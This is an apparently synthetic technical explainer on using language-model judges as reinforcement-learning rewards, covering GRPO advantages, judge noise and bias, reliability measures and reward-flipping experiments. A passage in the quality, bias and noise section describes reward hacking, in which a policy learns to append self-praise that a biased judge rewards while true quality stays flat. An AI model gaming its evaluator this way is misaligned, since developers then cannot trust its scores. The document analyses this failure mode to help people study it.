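# Language-model judge scores as reinforcement-learning rewards: noise, rating scales and tolerance of bias

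## What happens when a language model's score becomes the reward?

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, the output receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model already writes fluently, to make its answers more correct, helpful or safe.

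For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward by checking a maths answer against a key or running code against tests. Most chatbot requests have no answer key, and no such program can check whether, for example, an explanation of a diagnosis is clear, complete and safe. For these requests, developers increasingly use a second language model's score as the reward. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that scores its answers is called the judge.

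Training makes the policy better at getting high scores, which improves its performance on the task only as far as the scores track quality. A judge's scores can vary at random, and they can also be consistently biased towards some irrelevant feature of the text. These two faults affect the policy quite differently because of how training turns scores into changes in the model.

### From human raters to rubrics

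Using a language model's score as the reward grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the methods behind ChatGPT. In that method, people compare pairs of answers, typically tens of thousands in total. Developers then train a separate reward model to predict those preferences and use it to score the policy's answers.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with a language model's. They gave the model a short list of written principles and had it pick the less harmful of two responses. They kept human labels for helpfulness, trained a preference model on both sets of labels, and used that model's scores as the reward. They called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the change as replacing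 the probability that a human prefers one answer with an AI proxy. The open questions are then how well the proxy matches people and how its bias affects later steps.

In Anthropic's version, the language model's judgments reached the policy through a separate reward model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, removed that step. An off-the-shelf model rated each response from 1 to 10 during training, and the rating itself was the reward. Their main argument was that a reward model becomes stale, because it learns from the early policy's responses and the policy's writing drifts away from them as training proceeds. They also cited cost, estimating that labelling by a language model was more than ten times cheaper than human annotation. Using an off-the-shelf judge removes the stale training set but doesn't guarantee that the judge scores unfamiliar writing well.

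Researchers began using rubrics as rewards in 2025. A rubric lists the requirements for a response, called criteria, and usually gives each one a weight. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to draft a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, based on a reference answer. *DR Tulu* (2025) applied the idea to models that search for sources and write long answers with citations. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) groups two more 2025 methods with these, Rubric Anchors and Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback.

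Large releases now use judge rewards too. *Olmo 3* (2025) trains an open model on a mixture in which rules check maths, code and formatting instructions while a judge scores general chat. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the conventional reward model with a generative one, a language model that evaluates responses, and pairs it with rubric-guided training data. It also trains this evaluator with reinforcement learning.

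### The training loop

Suppose the prompt asks the model to explain to a patient why an antibiotic will not cure a cold. The usual algorithm for training with a judge's score as the reward is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning.

The policy first writes a group of several responses to the same prompt. The responses differ because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) used groups of eight, Gunjal and colleagues used sixteen, and *DeepSeekMath* used sixty-four.

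The judge then scores each response separately, usually once. Patel and colleagues use 64 prompts per training step and eight responses per prompt, so even one score per response requires 512 judgements before the policy changes.

Next, the algorithm converts scores into advantages. An advantage measures how much better a response scored than the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

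Suppose the eight explanations receive the scores below. Their mean is 5. The squared distances from the mean add up to 32, so the variance is 32/8 = 4 and the standard deviation is 2.

| Response | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Score minus mean | −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Advantage | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

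Training will make H much more likely, G somewhat more likely and A less likely. E and F scored exactly the average, so they don't push the model either way. A score of 7 gives a positive advantage here, but it would give a negative one in a group averaging 8. The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory that network would need.

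If an overly generous judge adds two points to every response's score, the advantages don't change, because the mean also rises by two. If all eight responses get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The *Olmo 3* recipe discards such groups and samples replacements.

Dividing by the standard deviation inflates advantages when the scores for a question barely vary, whether or not the differences reflect anything real. In a group with seven 7s and a single 8, the mean is 7.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the 8 gets an advantage of 2.65. That is larger than the advantage of the 9 in the table, which was four points above its group's mean. *Olmo 3* leaves out the division to avoid this inflation. Without it, the 8 would get 0.875 and the 9 would get 4.

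The last step updates the policy. Every token in a response inherits the response's advantage, so the opening sentence of H gets the same credit as its best paragraph. For each token the algorithm computes ρ, the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. It then adjusts the policy to increase the average of

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage) − β × KL

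The "clip" function limits ρ to a narrow band. With ε at 0.2, for example, raising a well-scored token's probability by more than 20 per cent brings no further gain, so no single batch can move the policy very far.

The final term is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the model it started from. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. GRPO estimates it at each token as q − log q − 1, where q is the starting model's probability for the token divided by the current policy's. If the policy has not changed, q is 1 and the penalty is zero. If the policy has doubled the token's probability, q is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19. Multiplying by the coefficient β reduces this to about 0.008 at *DeepSeekMath*'s setting of 0.04 and to about 0.0002 at the 0.001 that Patel and colleagues used. Both values are small compared with advantages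 of around 1, and *Olmo 3* removes the penalty to let the policy change more freely.

The updated policy then generates new groups of responses to new prompts, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. The steps are the same whatever produces the scores. *DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model, and a language-model judge can replace it.

### Three forms of judge reward

The simplest form is one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues give the judge the prompt and the response, ask for a whole number from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent), and rescale it to between 0 and 1. The meaning of "overall quality" is left to the judge. Where a reference answer exists, the developer can also give it to the judge for comparison, as Gunjal and colleagues and *Olmo 3* do for some prompts.

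Lee and colleagues averaged the numbers from 1 to 10, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it, rather than having the judge print one number. If the judge puts 20 per cent on a 6, 50 per cent on a 7 and 30 per cent on an 8, the rating is 7.1, whereas a single printed rating could be any of the three.

In the second form, the judge still returns one rating but is given a rubric. The rubric may be specific to the prompt, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, or the same for every prompt. Patel and colleagues used a general rubric with five requirements, including safety, factual accuracy and following instructions, and five softer qualities, such as logic, conciseness and tone. A response that breaks any requirement should get the lowest score. Otherwise, the judge weighs the items against each other, and nobody can see exactly how.

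The third form takes the weighing away from the judge. The judge returns a pass or a fail on each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts:

reward = total weight of the criteria passed / total weight of all criteria

One of the medical questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* concerns a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is itself dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria:

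- two "essential" ones, to apply the formula and to recommend about 150;
- three "important" ones, to justify the partial dose, show the working and use the patient's data;
- one "optional" one, to interpret the base deficit, a measure of how severe the acidosis is;
- one "pitfall", about neglecting the risk of overcorrection.

For training, Gunjal and colleagues weight an essential criterion at 1.0, an important one at 0.7, an optional one at 0.3 and avoiding a pitfall at 0.9. The weights in this example add up to 5.3. A response that omits only the optional remark earns 5.0/5.3, or 0.94. Another response applies the formula correctly and uses the patient's data, but then recommends the full 780. If it passes only the criteria for the formula and the data, it earns 1.7/5.3, or 0.32.

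This form makes it easy to locate particular mistakes. If the judge wrongly decides that the dangerous response gives a safe dose, the reward rises from 0.32 to 0.51. This is a false positive, where a criterion passes when it should fail; a false negative is the reverse. Grading against an answer key is the simplest case of the same formula, with one criterion and a program in place of the judge.

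### Quality, bias and noise

Whatever its form, the reward can be split into parts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is the score the response deserves, which in practice nobody observes directly. Bias is systematic error tied to some property of the response. Wang and colleagues mention wordiness, flattery and claims in the response about its own correctness. Noise is variation in the score of the same response that is unrelated to the response's properties. It arises partly because the judge is a language model that picks its output partly at random. Noise can be large. Patel and colleagues describe a judge that might give the same response a 2 on one reading and a 10 on another.

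In the antibiotic example, suppose all eight explanations deserve a 6, but two end with the sentence "This answer is complete and medically accurate." The judge is biased toward self-praise and gives those two an 8. The group's mean is 6.5 and its standard deviation about 0.87, so the two self-praising responses get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The update makes the closing sentence more likely. On the next prompt, perhaps about back pain, more responses contain it, and the judge rewards it again. The bias pushes in the same direction each time, so its effect accumulates.

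Eventually all eight responses end in self-praise. The bias then cancels out of the advantages, just as general leniency does, and training no longer pushes the model toward self-praise. But the average score is now 8, and the explanations are no better than before. Wang and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" for cases where the bias part of the average score grows while true quality stays flat or falls.

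Now suppose the judge doesn't favor self-praise but scores erratically, and two of the eight responses get an 8 by luck. Their advantages are again 1.73, so the update reinforces whatever they contained, say a mention of viruses in the first line, just as it would reinforce self-praise. On the next prompt, the lucky responses have other features. A mention of viruses is as likely to coincide with bad luck as with good, so although individual updates still move the model around, the pushes for and against it average out to zero over many prompts. The policy can't learn to get lucky scores, because no phrase, format or tone makes them more likely.

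The distinction between noise and bias assumes that noise is unrelated to the response, but real judges' errors can depend on it. On a scale that stops at 10, errors can only lower a flawless response's score, but they can raise or lower a mediocre one's. The average error then depends on how good the response is, so part of what looked like noise is bias by the definitions above.

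## How much do a judge's scores vary when nothing has changed?

The simplest way to measure judge noise is to have a judge score the same response several times. Patel and colleagues did this under conditions close to those of training. They drew 1,000 prompts at random from UltraFeedback, a public collection of varied requests, and used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to generate eight responses to each. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, then scored every response 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10 with the same instructions each time. Any differences among a response's 16 scores therefore came from random sampling of the judge's output.

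Training depends on how the responses in a group compare with each other, so Patel and colleagues checked whether the 16 scorings put the eight responses in the same order. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 when every scoring gives the same order and close to 0 when the orders show no overall agreement. The table shows an invented example in which a judge scores a group of four responses three times.

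| Response | Scoring 1 | Scoring 2 | Scoring 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| D | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Calculating W starts with ranking the responses within each scoring from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest) and adding up each response's ranks. The totals are 4 for A, 7 for B, 8 for C and 11 for D. Their average is 7.5, and their squared distances from it add up to 25. If all three scorings had put the responses in the same order, the totals would have been 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the squared distances would have added up to 45. W is the ratio of the two sums, 25/45, or about 0.56.

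Training normally uses only one of these scorings. The first gives response B an advantage of 0.51, so the update reinforces it, whereas the second gives it an advantage of −1.43, so the update makes it less likely.

Across the 1,000 prompts, the median W was 0.614, with a long tail of lower values. Sixteen random orders would give an average W of about 0.06, so the judge's scorings agreed far more than chance would predict. But a W of 0.614 means that two scorings of the same group have an average rank correlation of only about 0.59. Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs a W of at least 0.9, since all 16 scorings come from the same model and ought to agree closely. They did not test this threshold by training with judges above and below it.

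A low W can mean that the judge is erratic, or that the eight responses are so close in quality that tiny changes in score reorder them. The spread of scores for a single response helps distinguish the two explanations. In the worst cases, the standard deviation was near 4.5, which is about the largest possible on a scale from 1 to 10 and requires roughly half the scores to be at the bottom and half at the top.

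The rule that one broken requirement means the lowest score may have contributed to these extremes. A judge that can't reliably tell whether a claim is false could give the same response the lowest score one time and a high score the next. The judge also had to give its rating without first reasoning in writing.

Other judges are inconsistent too. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent rating for that response. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran judges three times on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and the most consistent judge gave the same judgement all three times in only 61.3 per cent of cases. The same judge was noticeably more consistent when assessing summaries.

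### Lowering the temperature

Patel and colleagues ran their judge at temperature 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 1, the model samples tokens according to the probabilities it has computed, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. A developer who wants steadier scores can lower the temperature.

Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removes much of the noise. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 per cent of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70 per cent at temperature 1. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored responses three times at temperature 0 and gave the same score each time in 94 per cent of cases. Raising the temperature to 0.3 made little difference.

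*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 11 essay-scoring judges at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Lowering the temperature to 0 removed between 38 per cent and all of the variance in repeated scores, depending on the judge. Scores can still vary at temperature 0 because servers process requests in batches of varying size, which causes tiny rounding differences that can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Temperature had almost no effect on how harsh the judges were, moving their average scores by at most 9 points in 1,000.

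None of these experiments used groups of responses that one policy gave to the same prompt, so they don't show how much Patel and colleagues' W would rise at temperature 0.

Steadier scores are not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a judge puts a 55 per cent probability on a score of 9 and 45 per cent on a score of 1. At temperature 1, its scores vary between the two. At temperature 0, it returns 9 every time, although its expected score is 5.4, and the output doesn't show how unsure it was. Lee and colleagues' method of weighting each possible score by its probability would return 5.4. *LLM Judges as Raters* concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate", meaning that repeated scoring makes the result steadier without removing the bias. On three of the paper's four essay sets, even the best judge was no closer to the human scores than two trained human raters were to each other.

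### Comparing signal with noise

Whether a reward is usable depends on how large the noise is relative to the differences between the responses being scored. Noise of half a point is harmless if the responses in a group differ by four points, but it hides a difference of a fifth of a point. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe in *Thomson* how they compared noise with these differences while training a model for legal, tax and news work at Thomson Reuters.

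Their method treats each score as the response's expected score, meaning the average that the judge would give over endless repetitions, plus noise that is independent from one scoring to the next. The variances of independent quantities add up, so across a group

variance of single scores = variance of expected scores + noise variance

The variance of expected scores is the signal. Nobody can observe it directly, but repeated scoring gives estimates of the other two terms, and the signal is the difference between them. Dividing by the noise variance gives

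signal-to-noise ratio = (variance of single scores / noise variance) − 1

Chen and colleagues report the square root of this quantity, so a ratio of 4 here is a 2 in their terms.

The invented table has everything the calculation needs:

- **Noise.** The variances in the last column average 2.5.
- **Single scores.** Pick one score at random for each response, as training does, and calculate the variance across the four. Averaged over all possible picks, it is 3.33.
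- **Signal.** Subtracting 2.5 from 3.33 leaves 0.83.

The ratio is 0.83/2.5, or 0.33, so the noise variance is three times the signal variance.

The variance of the four means, 1.67, overstates the signal because the average of three noisy scores still contains a third of the noise variance, or 0.83 here. Without subtracting that, the ratio would double to 0.67. Even a judge that scored at random would produce means that differ, but with the subtraction its ratio is zero on average. In any one small group the estimate can be far off, or even negative, so Chen and colleagues pool the results over many prompts.

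Patel and colleagues' figures convert roughly to the same measure. If a rank correlation of 0.59 means that 59 per cent of the variance within a group is signal, their median prompt has a ratio of about 1.4. Their conjectured threshold of 0.9 would be a ratio of about 8.

Chen and colleagues calculated the ratio on a fixed set of prompts and responses whenever they considered changing the judge model, its instructions, its reasoning effort or the number of criteria it assessed per call. They rejected set-ups in which noise dominated. They call the ratio imperfect but say it predicted whether a reward would improve during training. They give no measured ratios with that claim, so it is hard to tell how accurate the predictions were or what cut-off would be sensible.

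They used the screening and checks against expert opinion to help design their rewards. They use small judges for simple tasks and switch to a stronger one when better instructions and rubrics still don't separate the responses reliably. They use full reasoning only for the hardest judgements. One call can cover several related checks, but they test how many to include, because too many make the grading ambiguous.

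For reasoning and drafting tasks, they also replaced a single overall score with four to six criteria. They say a judge asked for one overall score has to weigh several qualities at once, and weighs them differently each time. Verdicts on single criteria can be very steady. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), repeated verdicts agreed at a rate of 0.983.

The ratio shows whether a judge distinguishes between responses consistently, but the differences the judge picks up may have nothing to do with quality. A judge that simply counted words, for example, would have no noise and an infinite ratio. Chen and colleagues are therefore right not to try to maximize the ratio.

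### Agreement across prompts and within a group

Published reliability figures for judges are often much higher than a W of 0.614. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the reliability coefficient for repeated scores was 0.977 out of 1. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, nine of 12 judges reached at least 0.80 with a single score per essay, even at temperature 0.7. Lower temperatures and different judges explain part of the gap, and differences in what is being compared explain another part.

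Suppose a judge scores thousands of responses to many prompts, and then scores them all again. Responses to easy prompts average 8, and responses to hard ones average 4. Both rounds will show this difference, so the two sets of scores will correlate well even if the judge can barely tell apart two responses to the same prompt.

In the invented table, the signal variance within the group is 0.83 and the noise variance is 2.5, so signal makes up 25 per cent of the total. If there were many such groups, and their average scores had a variance of 4, the stable part of the variance across all responses would be 4.83 out of 7.33, or 66 per cent. Two rounds of scoring would then correlate at about 0.66 across all responses but only 0.25 within a group.

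Because GRPO compares each score with its group's mean, only the agreement within the group is any use to it.

Patel and colleagues found signs of this pattern in their data. Their plot of each response's average score showed clear bands by prompt, and they concluded that the general level of the judge's scores depended mainly on the prompt and much less on the particular response. This doesn't inflate their W, because they calculated it separately for each prompt.

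A wide range of quality has a similar effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* scored responses that ran from aligned to misaligned, and the essays in *LLM Judges as Raters* probably differ more than eight answers from one model do. A judge can be very consistent about such large differences and still be erratic about small ones. If the policy's responses become more alike during training, the signal shrinks and the signal-to-noise ratio falls, even though the judge and its noise haven't changed. Patel and colleagues measured W on responses from an untrained policy, so their figure is weak evidence about the later stages of a run.

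### Changing the judge's instructions

Scores also change when a developer rewords the judge's instructions. Patel and colleagues mention this as one source of noise, but they kept the instructions fixed in their experiment, so it did not affect the W of 0.614.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) measured how scores shift when the instructions change in ways that should not matter. Five judges scored responses from 1 to 5, with the temperature set to 0 to limit randomness. Listing the score descriptions from 5 down to 1, instead of 1 up to 5, changed between 20 and 24 per cent of GPT-4o's scores, usually by one point. It changed between 32 and 46 per cent of the scores from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller judge. Replacing the digits with Roman numerals changed 52 per cent of Qwen3-32B's scores on one set of questions. A few of these changes may be due to randomness,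 since temperature 0 does not make every judge deterministic.

A change of wording may move all the scores up or down without affecting their order. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) tested this on solutions to research-level maths problems. For two judges, it averaged 64 scores per solution, which removes most of the sampling noise, and compared the rankings under different instructions. The correlations were all above 0.9, so for those judges the wording mostly affected the level of the scores. (A Qwen3-30B judge in the same study gave most solutions scores near 10, which leaves little room to rank them.)

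A judge's stability across wordings is separate from its reliability. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measures both. One judge, rating the factual consistency of summaries, varied very little across wordings, with a coefficient of 0.07, but had a reliability of only 0.55. Another judge, rating coherence, had a reliability of 0.94 but varied about four times as much across wordings.

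Lowering the temperature also doesn't fix every kind of instability. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested how consistently Qwen3-30B, the model Patel and colleagues used, chose between pairs of answers. On the easier of two question sets, the model's index of unstable choices was 0.160 at temperature 0.1 and 0.162 at temperature 0.9, so most of that instability must come from something other than token sampling.

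The judge's instructions normally stay the same during a training run, so scoring a response again doesn't average out the errors they cause. A shift that affects every response equally is harmless, but if the wording lowers the scores of only some responses, the difference recurs each time they are scored, and Chen and colleagues' method would count it as signal. To find such errors, a developer has to score the same group of responses under several wordings, repeating each enough times to average out the sampling noise, and check whether the ranking changes.

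## What does random noise in the scores do to the policy?

Random scoring errors don't teach the policy any particular habit, but they can weaken the average push toward better responses, and they add random variation to the updates. The size of each effect depends on whether the judge gives pass/fail verdicts or graded scores, and on whether the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation.

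### Pass/fail rewards

Suppose a judge awards 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Call its false-positive rate a and its false-negative rate b. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, an incorrect response earns 0.1 on average and a correct one earns 0.8. A perfect judge would separate them by 1, and this judge separates them by 0.7. In general,

average reward if correct − average reward if incorrect = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

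Subtracting the group's mean removes whatever all the responses have in common, so only this gap reaches the advantages. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that if the algorithm subtracts the mean and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the expected update shrinks by exactly 1 − a − b. (Their proof leaves out clipping.)

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the policy improves only when this factor is positive. At zero, the verdicts are no better than chance. Below zero, for example when a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, incorrect responses receive higher rewards on average than correct ones, and training makes the policy worse.

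The same arithmetic applies to each criterion in a rubric, so random errors change the criteria's relative weights if the judge makes more mistakes on some than on others. An essential criterion with a weight of 1.0 and error rates that add up to 0.5 counts for 0.5 on average. An important criterion with a weight of 0.7 and error rates that add up to 0.1 counts for 0.63, so the policy gains more from satisfying the important criterion than the essential one.

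GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which noise changes. El Mansouri and colleagues show that the whole factor becomes

(1 − a − b) × standard deviation without noise / standard deviation with noise

If a share p of the policy's responses to a prompt are correct, the standard deviation without noise is √(p(1 − p)). With noise, the same formula applies, but p is replaced by the share that the judge passes, a + (1 − a − b)p. With a at 0.1 and b at 0.2, the factor is 0.70 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, 0.56 for one it solves 10 per cent of the time and 0.31 for one it solves 2 per cent of the time. The signal also weakens on prompts that the policy nearly always solves, so GRPO loses the most signal on the hardest and easiest prompts.

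On hard prompts, false positives do more damage than false negatives, because most responses are incorrect and the judge has more chances to pass one by mistake. When 10 per cent of responses are correct, swapping the two rates, so that the false-positive rate a rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the false-negative rate b falls from 0.2 to 0.1, lowers the factor from 0.56 to 0.47.

### Graded scores

On a graded scale, errors can be positive or negative and may cancel out. If each score is the response's expected score plus an error that averages zero, the group's mean also has an average error of zero, so the score minus the mean is correct on average. When an algorithm uses this difference without further scaling, noise adds variance but does not weaken the average training signal.

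Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the signal. In a large group, GRPO divides by the square root of the combined signal and noise variance, when without noise it would divide by the square root of the signal variance alone. The expected advantage shrinks by

√(signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)) = √(SNR / (1 + SNR))

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. A ratio of 0.25 gives √0.2, or 0.447, so the average push toward better responses is less than half as strong as it would be without noise. At the ratio of about 1.4 estimated earlier for Patel and colleagues' median prompt, the factor is 0.76.

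Noise also makes the policy updates more random, which a developer can't fix by raising the learning rate, as they could if the signal were only weaker. GRPO's advantages always have a variance of 1, however noisy the scores are. When the ratio of signal variance to noise variance is 0.25, signal accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in the advantages and noise for the other 80. Skipping the division by the standard deviation leaves these proportions unchanged.

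The policy can still learn from noisy scores by averaging over more responses. Detecting the effect of a text feature as precisely as with noise-free scores takes roughly 1 + 1/SNR times as many responses, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. That is five times as many at a ratio of 0.25, and 1.7 times as many at 1.4.

These factors describe the average gradient, the direction and size of the change computed from the rewards. The model's weights may not change in proportion to it. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) point out in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales each gradient using earlier ones. Clipping also breaks the exact proportions once the policy has moved far enough from the one that generated the responses.

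### Noise near the ends of the scale

In the graded case, we assumed that errors average zero. This can't be true when the correct score is at either end of a bounded scale, because errors there can go only one way.

Suppose a judge returns the deserved score 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks a whole number from 1 to 10 at random, which averages 5.5. A response that deserves a 10 then averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 9.1, and one that deserves a 1 averages 1.9. The gap between them shrinks from 9 points to 7.2, so even the mean-centred signal falls to 80 per cent of its original size. Noise always shrinks the signal on a pass/fail scale because the only two scores are the ends of the scale.

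Very large noise also forces the average toward the middle of the scale. In Patel and colleagues' worst cases, roughly half of a response's scores must have been at each end of the scale, so its average was about 5.5. If any of those responses deserved a 10, the judge underrated it by about 4.5 points on average.

### A group that is almost tied

GRPO is most sensitive to noise when the responses in a group are equally good. Suppose all eight responses deserve an 8, but the judge gives one of them a 7 by chance. The standard deviation is small, as in the earlier example of seven 7s and a single 8, so dividing by it inflates the difference. The response scored 7 gets an advantage of −2.65, and the other seven get 0.38 each.

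The size of the slip makes no difference. If seven scores in a group of eight are equal, the odd one out always gets an advantage of √7, or 2.65, above or below zero. A stray 1 would get the same −2.65 as the stray 7. In a group of 16, the figure is √15, or 3.87. (Some implementations divide by seven instead of eight when they calculate the variance, which changes −2.65 to −2.47.)

If each score has a 5 per cent chance of being off by a point, about a third of the groups that should have tied will produce non-zero advantages. *Olmo 3*'s rule of discarding tied groups doesn't remove them, because their scores are no longer tied.

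When all eight responses to a prompt are equally good, noise is equally likely to lower the score of any one of them, so its average effect on the policy is zero. Each such group still gives the policy a full-strength update in a random direction. These groups become more common as training succeeds, because the policy answers more prompts equally well every time.

### Slower learning or a lower end point?

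If noise only weakens the signal, longer training might make up for it. Rad and colleagues give a mathematical argument for this. They treat each response to a prompt as either correct or incorrect and follow the share that is incorrect, q, as GRPO trains on pass/fail rewards:

rate of change of q = −η × (1 − a − b) / (standard deviation with noise) × q²(1 − q)²

Here η is the learning rate. As long as 1 − a − b is positive, the right-hand side stays negative until q reaches zero. In their terms, noise affects the "rate" of learning and not its "fate", because it slows the decline in q but doesn't stop it.

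But the delay can be very long. Late in training, q falls in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives, where t is the training time, but only in proportion to 1/t if there are some. With false negatives, cutting the remaining errors to a hundredth therefore requires 100 times the total training time so far, rather than ten times. The argument also assumes that the policy sometimes gets the prompt right initially, that training can continue indefinitely and that there is no KL penalty.

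With a KL penalty, noise lowers the final success rate. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that training settles where the reward balances the penalty's pull toward the starting model, and noise weakens the reward signal. The effect should be small at common settings. For a prompt that the starting model solves 30 per cent of the time, with the penalty weight β at *DeepSeekMath*'s 0.04, their formula gives a final success rate of about 98 per cent even with error rates as high as 0.4 and 0.5. A limited training budget is therefore more likely to cause large drops in performance than a KL penalty of this size.

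### Experiments that flip rewards

Researchers test these predictions by deliberately corrupting the rewards on tasks with checkable answers. They then compare the trained policy's answers with the correct ones.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems using Proximal Policy Optimization, the older alternative to GRPO, without a KL penalty. For a random share of questions, they flipped the reward of every response, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. With rewards flipped on 40 per cent of questions, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from 5 per cent to a peak of 72.02 per cent, compared with a peak of 75.85 per cent with clean rewards. Training collapsed when they flipped rewards on 50 per cent of questions, where 1 − a − b is zero.

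Another experiment in the same paper weakens the common argument from this result that noise is harmless. In it, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model just for using phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking its answers. Accuracy rose from 5 per cent to a peak of 70.21 per cent, then fell because the model reasoned at such length that it ran out of room to answer. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require correct rewards. Checking the answers raised the peak by about 5.6 points, and flipping the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions lowered it by 3.8. By this measure, the noise removed about two-thirds of what correct rewards contributed, though comparing peak scores gives only a rough estimate.

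The effect of noise also depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiment at a flip rate of 30 per cent. The theory predicts only slower learning at that rate, because 1 − a − b is still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning, which also limited its performance with clean rewards.

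Plesner and colleagues compared different patterns of error at the same rate. They used GRPO to train models on 374 short Python problems, with 16 responses per problem and three tests per response. The reward was the share of tests passed. They corrupted 10 per cent of the results in four ways and recorded the best score on 90 other problems, using the correct tests:

| What they flipped together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
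|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every result in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for every response in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every test for a single response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| A single test result | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flipping the whole group lowered performance by 0.5 to 0.9 points, while flipping single responses or results lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

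The near-tied group may help explain the difference. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage, so the update goes in exactly the wrong direction 10 per cent of the time. A group in which every response is correct stays tied even when flipped. But if single responses are flipped instead, each with a 10 per cent chance, a group of 16 correct responses loses its tie 81 per cent of the time, and the update then pushes the policy strongly away from correct responses. Plesner and colleagues agree that the algebra differs between the patterns but caution that this doesn't prove which one trains better models.

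Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they thought that flipping them for single outputs would only make rewards sparser and slow training. Plesner and colleagues' results are evidence against that assumption. A judge that scores each response separately makes a fresh random error each time, which resembles flipping single outputs, the more damaging pattern. Tolerance of 40 per cent whole-question flips is therefore a poor guide to how much judge noise a policy can tolerate.

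Plesner and colleagues' most thorough results also concern whole-group flips, with three to six runs of Qwen3-8B at each flip rate. Late in training, the average loss was under one point at rates up to 20 per cent, 2.0 points at 30 per cent and 8.4 points at 40 per cent. Even these averages are uncertain; at 20 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

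El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the rewards of individual responses, with more false negatives than false positives, and trained without dividing by the standard deviation. The table gives the final accuracy of two small models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, without the noise correction they propose.

| False-positive and false-negative rates | 1 − a − b | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
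|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 74.33 | 65.69 |
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.11 | 60.11 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.40 | 59.84 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.92 | 52.99 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.21 | 50.18 |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.38 | 34.98 |

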